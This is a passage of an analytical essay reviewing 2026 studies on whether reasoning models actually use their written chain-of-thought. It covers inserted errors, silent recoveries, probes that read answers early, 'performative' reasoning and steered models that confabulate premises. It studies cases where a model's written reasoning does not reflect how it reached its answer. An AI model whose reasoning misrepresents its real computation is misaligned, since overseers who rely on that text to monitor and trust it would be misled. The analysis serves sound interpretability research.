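Reasoning models, which developers train to write long solutions before answering, show the clearest signs of computing new steps in writing. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine such models at five points in their own correct solutions and inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text. The models nearly always still reached the right answer, though larger models recovered more reliably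 and early interruptions did more harm. After some kinds of interruption, they wrote more than three times as much as before, often starting with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the solutions instead, the models expressed less doubt, wrote less and made more mistakes. A model that had already computed the answer would have little need to write more after an interruption, but the extra length does not prove that the model used the text to reach its answer.

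A model can also recompute a step briefly without mentioning the error. In one of Yee and colleagues' examples, a 10-acre farm yields 5 tons of grapes per acre. After they changed the 5 to a 7 in the written solution, the model continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre = 50 tons" and calculated the rest in writing. This is a silent recovery because the model never mentioned the 7, but it still reached the answer through written steps. Jia and Mu instructed their judge to count as silent bypass any continuation that reaches the right answer by a completely different line of reasoning. The 94.5% therefore includes an unknown number of recoveries in which the model reached the answer through newly written reasoning.

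A model can also recover without correcting the error in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning that these models write before replying to the user. In one case, the model carried the error through its reasoning and ended with $20, but then replied with the correct $18. Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right reply on 55 to 78% of GSM8K problems.

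The models might have recovered by solving the problem again from the question after the reasoning ended. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and the models still sometimes answered correctly after a wrong conclusion. The rest of the reasoning must therefore have held enough correct information to rebuild the answer, so this backup depends on the text. They also found that the activations during these replies could be distinguished almost perfectly from those during ordinary correct replies, which would be surprising if the same latent computation had produced the answer both times. But the difference could also come from the text, since only the recovered replies followed corrupted reasoning. Phan and colleagues then showed that activations also differ between recovered and unrecovered runs, both of which follow corrupted reasoning.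 This makes it more likely that the activations reflect the recovery itself, but it does not establish what produced the answer in the ordinary runs.

### From the altered run to the original one

When a model recovers from an inserted error, Jia and Mu infer that the written reasoning did not causally determine the output. Their inference depends on four premises when applied to the pencil problem.

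1. After the change from 36 to 37, the model still answers 29.
2. The written 37 did not produce that answer.
3. Something other than the altered step therefore produced it.
4. Whatever produced 29 in the altered run also produced it in the original run.

The conclusion is that the written 36 did not produce the original 29. The experiment establishes the first premise by observation, but the other three premises depend on how the model recovered.

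| | Constant latent route | Triggered latent route | Fresh written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer is still 29 | True | True | True |
| 2. The 37 did not produce it | True | True | True |
| 3. Something else did | True: latent computation | True: latent computation | True: the new text |
| 4. The same thing produced the original 29 | True | False | False |
| Conclusion: the 36 did not produce the original 29 | True | False | Undecided |

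With a constant latent route, all four premises hold and the conclusion is correct. With a triggered route, the fourth premise is false, because the latent computation that recovered the answer did not take place in the original run, and the written 36 did produce the original 29. Concluding otherwise is like stopping the first assassin from firing, seeing the second one kill the dictator, and inferring that the second was the killer in the original story.

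If the model recovered by writing new steps, the fourth premise is again false, because the original run contained no error to repair. It therefore remains unclear how the model originally reached 29. The inference is also wrong about the altered run, where written reasoning did determine the output, through the new steps rather than the text the experimenter had changed.

A written step with an error inserted may still help the model reach the right answer. In the line "3 × 12 = 37", the false result contributes nothing to that answer, but the model may rely heavily on the rest of the line, which specifies the multiplication to perform. In that case, the model has only partly bypassed the step.

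Jia and Mu are right if "determine" is read in the weaker sense of counterfactual dependence, because a recovery shows that the answer did not depend on that step being correct. That is enough for one of the uses they have in mind. A developer who fears that a false search result will slip into a model's reasoning wants to know whether the final answer would change, and the corruption test measures that. But Jia and Mu also write that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning and that the written steps are decorative. Those claims are about undisturbed runs, and counterfactual independence does not support them when a backup may exist.

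Jia and Mu caution that a high bypass rate is compatible with faithful text, because the steps might correctly describe a computation that the model carries out internally. This caution concerns whether the text is accurate, and leaves in place the assumption that the model does not use the text. Kang and colleagues question that assumption. They note that what a model writes after an intervention shows how it reasons then, but not how it would have reasoned without the intervention.

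### Why the difficulty gradient does not help

The rise in error propagation with task difficulty does not settle whether the model uses its written steps on easy tasks. Jia and Mu interpret the rise as a transition from decorative steps on easy tasks to load-bearing ones on hard tasks. But it would also occur if the model used its steps on every task and had fewer backups on the hard ones.

Suppose, using made-up figures close to the measured rates, that Gemma can reach the answer without the altered step on 96% of GSM8K problems and 59% of BBH problems. Errors will propagate on the remaining 4% and 41% whether the step is idle wherever Gemma has this other way of reaching the answer, or Gemma always uses the step and turns to the other way only when the step is wrong.

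The gradient thus measures how often a backup exists, and both interpretations predict fewer backups on harder problems. They also make the same prediction for Llama 3.1, which presumably has fewer backups than Gemma because it is weaker.

The position of the error doesn't settle the question either. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors inserted a quarter of the way through the solution, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. Jia and Mu mention that the model may become more committed to an answer as it writes, which would make late steps matter less. But a late error also comes after more correct steps, from which the model can rebuild the answer, and leaves fewer steps in which to go wrong. Researchers need evidence from unaltered runs to tell whether the written steps were idle or a backup was held back.

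### Silent corrections of a model's own mistakes

Mistakes that models make unprompted are one source of such evidence. If a constant latent route usually supplies the answer whatever the text contains, a model's own mistakes should often leave the answer unharmed, and its solutions should contain errors that are corrected without comment. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched for these, which they call restoration errors. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solve about 23,000 problems in mathematics and physics. A language model then checked the correct solutions in several passes for mistakes that a later step or the final answer corrected without acknowledgement.

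Arcuschin and colleagues found very few restoration errors. Depending on the model, the share of correct solutions containing one ranged from zero to 0.12% on GSM8K, from 0.4 to 2.1% on MATH, a collection of harder school mathematics, and from 0.2 to 2.1% on selected MMLU subjects. They suspect that even these cases mostly reflect contamination, which means that the problems were in the training data and the model remembered the answer. Their direct evidence is thin, since it consists of models reciting parts of problems from a different competition. At least one of their examples looks more like a slip of notation than a remembered answer. GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y for a number of bananas, then calculated 2 × 70 = 140 two steps later.

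This scarcity is some evidence against a latent route that constantly overrides the text, but weaker evidence than the low percentages suggest. The percentages are shares of all correct solutions, and strong models rarely make mistakes on school problems. The relevant figure would be the share of mistakes that the models silently correct, which requires counting the uncorrected mistakes too.

Phan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of recovery without inserted errors. The smallest of their three DeepSeek models ended its reasoning with a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. In about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems), it still gave the right reply, a far lower recovery rate than after inserted errors. Phan and colleagues take this contrast to mean that models seldom use their ability to correct errors in ordinary runs.

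A model's own mistakes occur mainly on problems it finds hard, where it is least likely to have a backup, whereas an experimenter can insert an error into a problem the model would otherwise solve easily. The model's own mistakes are also often of a different kind. When Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written unaided, only 7 contained a calculation error of the sort they had been inserting.

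## Late preemption: the answer is settled before the written reasoning ends

A model may already favor 29 when it reads the pencil problem, and only then write out the calculation. This is late preemption only if latent computation fixed the answer before the written steps could, the model's preference did not shift afterwards, and the written steps would have led to the same answer if latent computation had not fixed it first.

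Researchers have good evidence on how early they can find an answer inside a model. They have much less evidence on whether that answer later changes, and hardly any on whether the written reasoning could have produced it alone.

### How researchers detect an early answer

The simplest method is forced answering, a version of the truncation test in which researchers can also record the probability of each possible answer. The model may not have had the answer before the interruption, because it can compute the answer during the forward passes that output it. Shalev Merin's letter problems showed how much a model can work out at the answer token.

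A probe can be trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations without interrupting the reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used attention probes, which combine the activations from every position so far in one layer and learn which positions to weight most. Averaged over all points in the reasoning, the best probe correctly predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to exam questions 88% of the time. A linear probe, which reads one position at a time, was correct 32% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance.

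R1 therefore does not represent its answer at every token in a form that a linear probe can read, and the attention probe has to combine information from several tokens. The probe might then work out an answer before the model has. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random answers, and it did no better than chance. But a probe trained on random answers would fail on new questions even if it were capable of working out real answers itself.

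The logit lens needs no training because it applies the model's own final operation to activations from an intermediate layer, turning them into probabilities for the next token. This shows which words the activations already favor as output, but it can miss an answer that the model stores in another form.

Boppana and colleagues also used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a text monitor to check how much the text had revealed. It read the question and the reasoning so far, then named the answer the text pointed to or replied "N/A". They instructed it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. If a probe finds the answer long before the monitor does, the model being studied may have had the answer without writing it down, although the cautious instructions also widen the gap by making the monitor respond later.

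### Recall questions and multistep questions

Boppana and colleagues studied R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They took questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

On MMLU, probes and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Some probes on R1 beat chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during a response and averaged the gap between the slopes. They call reasoning performative when this gap is large.

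| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The scores compare rates of improvement, so a score near zero does not mean that the probe and the monitor were equally accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe remained somewhat more accurate. The contrast between the two question sets is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1. The GPQA-Diamond result for GPT-OSS is harder to trust because Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond the probes predicted only 51% of GPT-OSS's answers, compared with 68% of R1's.

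In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step and never fell below that level. These responses are the best candidates for late preemption. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of R1's choice as soon as the question ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

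Boppana and colleagues also looked for inflection points, where the text backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realization. They write that these occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but their counts show a weaker pattern. R1's responses with high probe confidence contained 0.020 inflection points per step, about half the 0.045 in its other responses. Inflection points also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. In windows of ten steps, the relationship differed between models and question sets, and it changed with the size of the window.

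Probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with four smaller models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Average probe accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% for the smallest to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. In the smallest, accuracy started near chance and climbed steeply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the idea that larger models can answer more of the questions without written reasoning. But the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar accuracy curves, and many probes on the larger two failed to find the answer, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

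Boppana and colleagues also simulated stopping the reasoning once the probe reached a set confidence level, and used the probe's answer. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on questions where R1 seemed to work toward its answer in writing, much of the text came after it could have stopped.

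### Steps that leave the answer's probability unchanged

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports step-by-step measurements of nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The researchers counted a model as committed at a step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers called 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches confabulated steps, which they interpret as text written after the answer has stabilized.

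However, the criterion for a confabulated step does not require commitment. A step qualifies if the two measures disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. That also happens when the text has mentioned the correct answer but the answer's probability stays close to zero.

Such cases seem to be common. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the model had not committed at least two steps ahead of the text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figure was 99%, and the answer tended to appear in the logit lens after the text had stated it. Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities, never committed that early, yet all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated steps. The researchers examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely and found an average probability of 0.85 and no change of answer, but these were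 less than 2% of the total. The 58.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much text follows commitment.

Both measures also track the correct answer instead of the model's own. If a model settled on the wrong answer, 31, as soon as it had read the pencil problem and kept it throughout, the logit lens would show no commitment. And in a multiple-choice question, a model can mention the correct option just by listing the choices.

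The study's donor-corruption test is more direct. In 1,733 responses, the researchers replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another response, kept everything else and had the model answer again. This had no detectable effect on accuracy (a change of −0.002, p = 0.78). Replacing a neighboring or randomly chosen step instead lowered accuracy by about 0.02.

The researchers conclude that the models had ignored the confabulated steps in the original run. But the average combines opposite effects, since corrupting these steps raised accuracy by 0.097 on a task about tracking shuffled objects and lowered it by 0.088 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Most individual steps of any kind also made little difference, possibly because the rest of the text contained the same information. A model that can recover a missing step from the rest of the text might still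 have used that step when it was intact.

The results of a truncation test varied with the task in a way that is easier to understand. On four benchmarks with simple answers, cutting the text at a confabulated step gave accuracy 0.045 to 0.103 higher than cutting it one or two steps away. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, cutting at the confabulated step made no difference. The researchers suggest that on those harder problems, the model was often still computing its answer at the supposedly empty step.

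The strangest case is ProsQA, in which the model must trace connections through a network of invented categories. Accuracy was near zero without written steps and above 94% with them. Yet in one response, the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the model wrote more than 30 further steps. If latent computation could settle such answers from the question alone, the models should have answered more of them directly. Either the first written step contributed something essential, or the direct-answer test understated what the models could do, or a high logit-lens probability does not mean the answer is settled.

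### When the forced answer stops changing

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answer as it reasoned, whether or not the answer was correct. They made the model answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence, then found when its answer last changed. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote 760 more tokens after the last change.

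Results for individual tasks vary widely around the average. The table gives the share of responses in which the forced answer never changed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Problems with numeric answers | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

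In these responses, the model already gave its final answer when it had only the question. This is good evidence that the latent route could reach the answer first. The pattern is common on multiple-choice questions and rare on calculations. Even the low figures for calculations may be too high, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most likely next token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, they would miss a change from 29 to 23 because both begin with 2.

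The number of answer changes also depends on whether brief reversals count. On the numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per response. Datta and colleagues regard most of these changes as noise, and when they ignored answers that did not persist for several sentences, the number fell to 1.6. A model that keeps leaving and returning to the same answer favors it, but does not yet meet the definition of commitment, which requires that the preference no longer shift.

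On three collections of very hard questions, including GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME competition, the answers changed more often, but 32 to 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change. By the time the forced answer stops changing, the model has usually written a good deal, and those written steps may have settled the answer, so the result doesn't establish that latent computation reached it first.

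Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, provide evidence that they often do. They used only responses in which the reasoning made a clear difference, leaving out those where the model could answer correctly without it. They too forced an answer after each sentence, and measured the model's confidence. Usually one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, raised confidence far more than any other. In GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in many responses of Google's Gemma 4 26B, and after 43 to 68% in those of GPT-OSS-20B. They found that the type of model affected its position more than the task did.

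They then changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes fell in the text up to the boundary, and in 95% when they fell after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model could still read intact early steps when the later ones were changed, but had no intact later steps when the early ones were changed. Text after the boundary could still influence the outcome, since the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs when they changed half the later numbers, but the early steps clearly had most of the influence.

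In these responses, earlier written steps preempted later ones. For example, a model might settle on 29 after writing 36 but before writing the subtraction. The later steps don't affect the answer, but the answer still came by the written route. A finding that half of a response is redundant therefore doesn't show how often the latent route produced the answer.

### Problems without an early answer

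In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers on 12 tasks and found none on some of them. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small trained network that transforms the activations at one position and then applies the model's own output step, much like the logit lens. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks to make its reasoning short and direct.

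In the Parity task, the models had to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and they counted through it in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, it gave 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In Cycle, where the models had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer appeared only after the text had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly plan a step or two ahead.

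Xu and colleagues did find early signals on MMLU and on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. But the answers a probe read from the first few tokens of the reasoning were less accurate than those the same model gave when told to answer directly. The researchers take the early signal to be a rough impression of the answer, not the result of completed reasoning. They may be right, but a probe can also score lower because it misses information that the model would use.

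The kind of task explains most of the difference between these results and those of Boppana and colleagues. A model that remembers a fact can have the answer as soon as it has read the question, while counting a long sequence takes more dependent steps than it can do silently. Xu and colleagues confirmed that accuracy on Parity and Cycle was near chance without written steps, so the model could not have worked out the answer silently before writing. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports the same contrast within mathematics. When the researchers truncated the reasoning, accuracy on grade-school problems rose well before the answer appeared in the text, but on AIME problems it usually stayed low until late in the reasoning. Difficulty depends on the model, which may be why Garcia found early correct answers in under 5% of cases when small models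 solved grade-school problems.

How often a probe finds an early answer also depends on the model and the probe, as the MMLU results show. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning if their probe, Tele-Lens, was confident at any of the first five tokens, which required more than 90% of the probability to be on one answer. 12.4% of MMLU questions qualified. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe of R1 met a similar threshold at the start, and stayed above it, on 41%. R1 is about 20 times larger than Qwen3-32B and has probably learned more of the answers, but the R1 probe could also draw on all earlier positions, whereas Tele-Lens reads one. A linear probe limited to one position found almost nothing on R1, even on MMLU. Tele-Lens is more flexible than a linear probe, and its success at the end of Parity shows that it can read an answer once there is one, but it could have missed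 some early answers spread over several positions.

The results on Cycle and ProsQA are harder to reconcile. Both tasks require a model to follow links through a network, and in the direct-answer tests, models could not solve either without written steps. Yet Tele-Lens detects the answer at the end of the text on Cycle, while the logit lens detects it near the beginning on ProsQA. The tasks differ in detail, but the discrepancy also raises the question of what these methods detect.

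### The difference between decodable and settled

An answer is decodable if a researcher can read it from the activations. It is settled if the model's state favors it and no longer shifts. A probe can find an answer that is decodable but not settled, because it is trained only to predict what the model will eventually say. For example, after reading the pencil problem, a model must represent the numbers 3, 12 and 7 in some form, and those numbers determine the answer. A powerful enough probe could compute 29 from them before the model does.

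*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model will be right, which many probes address, from when its own preference becomes stable. A model's eventual correctness can become predictable at a different point from when its preference stabilizes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that when researchers elicited an answer directly at successive points in a written calculation, it usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper warns that being able to decode an answer early does not show that the model currently prefers it, or would still prefer it after further computation.

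A probe may also pick up a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They trained two probes of the same design on Qwen3.5-4B's activations from just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe for the next name was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%), and the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%). The final answer became readable only just before the model stated it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

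This is a particular problem for the logit lens, which shows what the activations favor as the next word. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a model derived a minimum value of 16. The logit lens still gave 16 a probability of zero after the line where the model derived it, and gave it a probability of one only at the next line, where the model stated the answer: "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

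But upcoming words do not explain the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison there with Qwen3-8B and a probe that could draw on all earlier positions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. They changed the model, task and probe at once, so they cannot say which change reversed the result.

A model may still change an answer that it strongly favors. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of code in Python 3. R1 at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and switched answers in both its text and its activations. Scalena and colleagues found many such temporary answers, to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.69 before dropping them. An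 experimenter who stopped at the first confident reading would have recorded each of these answers as a commitment.

How early a model appears to commit to an answer can also depend on how commitment is measured. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that replace written steps with a short series of internal states. They chose yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs gave different answers. One answer dominated from the first few steps when they scored both by the model's output probabilities, but when they read the internal states with a separate prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last step. Li and colleagues distinguish when an answer becomes available from when it becomes stable, and note that later steps may stabilize it.

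R1's 215 high-confidence MMLU responses come closest to meeting the full definition, because the probe's reading stayed strong from start to end. But they show only that nothing in those particular texts changed the model's answer. Experiments that alter the early signal are more informative about its influence. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that one such study flipped the model's answer in over half of cases.

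### Would the written steps have been enough?

If Billy had thrown a sponge instead of a rock, Suzy's throw would have been the only sufficient cause and there would have been no preemption. Similarly, steps written after the answer is settled count as a backup only if they would have led the model to the same answer had it not already been settled.

Stopping the reasoning early does not test whether the remaining text could have produced the answer. Boppana and colleagues and Datta and colleagues both report savings from stopping early, which show that the models did not need the rest of the text. That text may have been unnecessary because it would have produced the answer a second time, or because it could never have produced it. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the early answer while keeping the written steps, which neither group did.

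Two examples from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* illustrate the difference. In one, the 14-billion-parameter model that strongly favored its final answer from the first step had to find the fastest of five runners. It then calculated each runner's average speed correctly and named the fastest. A reader could have found the answer from those calculations, so they are a plausible backup. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B kept a probability of at least 0.89 on the correct option of a physics question through 15 steps, while its written calculation arrived at 0.5 meters per second instead of the correct 1.58. If that probability reflects a settled answer, the latent route produced it without any backup, because the written calculation led to a different answer.

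Much of the text after commitment is of neither kind. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often hedges there, or challenges and rechecks an answer it has already reached. A recheck that starts from the answer could catch a mistake, even though the same reasoning might not have found the answer.

Recall questions raise a further difficulty, because the early answer and the written reasoning depend on the same stored knowledge. When R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order", both routes would have failed if it had not known the term. The relevant comparison is with a run in which R1 has the knowledge but does not settle on an answer before it starts to write. In that run, R1 might well retrieve the fact while going through the options, which would make the text a backup. The text monitor offers some support for this, since it could eventually identify R1's choice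 from the text alone, but R1 may simply have stated its choice by then.

The evidence for the two halves of late preemption comes mostly from different kinds of question. Models most often settle the answer early when they can recall a fact, but it is unclear what the written steps would have achieved by themselves in those cases. The written steps are most clearly sufficient in calculations such as those Garcia used, where the models could rarely have settled the answer first. Late preemption is most likely on calculations that are easy for the model, such as the pencil problem for a strong model, because it can finish them silently and still write out every step needed to reach the answer.

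## Whether the early answer is final and whether it shapes the written steps

Comparing an early answer to the bottle that Suzy's rock shattered, and the written steps to Billy's rock, requires two assumptions. The first is that the steps cannot overturn the answer, just as Billy's rock cannot undo the shattering. The second is that the model writes the steps independently of the answer, just as Billy throws whether or not Suzy does. Experiments by Cox and colleagues count against both assumptions, though less clearly against the second.

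### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence about a historical event contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Logical Deduction: does a statement about the order of three objects fit a description of them?
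- Social Chemistry: is an action socially acceptable?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?

Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at that last colon, just before the model began writing its own reasoning. For each task, they used 500 training questions to average the activations that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no". The difference between the two averages was their probe direction. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations aligned with that direction. The probe's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" response scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

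They also altered the written reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In the removal test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In the misleading test, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer. The edited text was not allowed to state that answer, which reduces the problem Garcia found with models copying a stated answer.

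The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average.

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing steps | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 10 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | 0 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
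| Sports Understanding | 9 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probes were weakest on Logical Deduction, where written steps helped most. Cox and colleagues infer from this that the models work out those answers while writing.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Cox and colleagues treat removal as the direct test of whether a model forms its answer before it reasons. But, as in any forced-answer test, the model may compute the answer only when asked. The Logical Deduction results suggest this happens. In four of the five models, removal changed no more than 10% of answers, although the probes for those models scored only 0.69 to 0.78. Either the early answer was present in a form the probes could not detect, or the models computed the answer only when asked.

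### An answer that later text can overturn

Answers that probes decode equally well can differ widely in how easily misleading steps overturn them. The probes were almost perfect for every model on both Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, but misleading steps overturned more than half of the answers on Anachronisms and far fewer on Social Chemistry.

Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. By contrast, Billy's rock cannot break a bottle that is already broken. Under the earlier equation for late preemption, R = W and not S1, the written steps likewise have no effect once the model has committed. But in most of the altered Anachronisms runs, the steps did produce a new answer.

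When a model settles on an early answer of this kind, its final answer depends both on that early computation and on nothing later changing the result. Correct written steps may simply leave the early answer unchanged, but the final answer still depends on their not being misleading. By the test of counterfactual dependence, correct steps therefore count as a cause of the answer when the alternative is misleading steps, but usually not when the alternative is no steps at all.

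A defender of late preemption could reply that commitment concerns the actual run, in which nothing contradicted the early answer. This reply is good if the effect to be explained is the moment when the model first favored the answer, but weaker if it is the model's final answer, because the text could have changed that answer until the end.

The misleading steps even suggest the reverse of post-hoc reasoning. When the text conflicts with the early answer and the model follows the text, the text outranks the early answer, as the major outranks the sergeant in a case of trumping. If the text also outranks the early answer when the two agree, then the text causes the model's answer in ordinary cases. This inference is uncertain, because a false premise may also disrupt the latent computation that would otherwise have supported the early answer.

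A model can recover an overturned answer if it can keep reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. At 90 points where the model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence announcing a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately, the model gave the right answer 32% of the time and the inserted one 64%. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

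Correct answers were also fairly stable without interference. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the model first had a correct answer, chosen without regard to how the run ended, and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the answer. But the model had already written several hundred tokens by then, and those steps may have determined the answer.

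*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applied a similar test at successive points in the reasoning, using problems with more than one solution. The typical share of continuations that kept the original answer reached 90% for the first time between 40 and 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the version of the task. On such problems, the answer becomes final gradually, and much of the text is written before it does.

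### Steps written to fit the answer

To test whether the probe direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues used it to steer a model toward the wrong answer on questions the model had answered correctly. As a baseline, they steered with random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe direction.

Steering along the probe direction changed answers more often than steering along the random baseline directions, especially in the largest model of each family. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the study, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report that the probe direction changed the answer in over 50% of cases. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model that steering has reduced to guessing would also change half its answers to yes-or-no questions. The random directions did tend toward 50% at high strengths, so the evidence is how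 much more often the probe direction changed answers than they did.

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini read the steered responses that ended in a wrong answer and judge whether the premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. Two patterns are relevant to whether the written steps depend on the answer.

- Confabulation: the model invents a false premise, and the answer follows from it. In one sports question, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer accordingly.
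- Non-entailment: the premises are true, but the answer does not follow. One model read that a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car older than the jeep. It correctly deduced that the sports car is older than the wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.

Most responses had both a false premise and an answer that did not follow. In a random sample of 200, the judge put 108 in this group and labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, so many of them probably reflect general damage. The judge's labels are also imperfect, since it repeated 81.5% of them when it sorted the same 200 responses again.

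Confabulation is a problem for the comparison with Billy, because Billy throws the same way whatever Suzy does. In the Messi case, pushing the model toward a different answer also changed the steps it wrote. If the false premise in those steps then led the model to its final answer, the steps were a link between the early answer and the final one rather than a backup, so there would be no preemption. In the non-entailment cases, the steps still pointed to the old answer, which fits a latent route that overrides the text.

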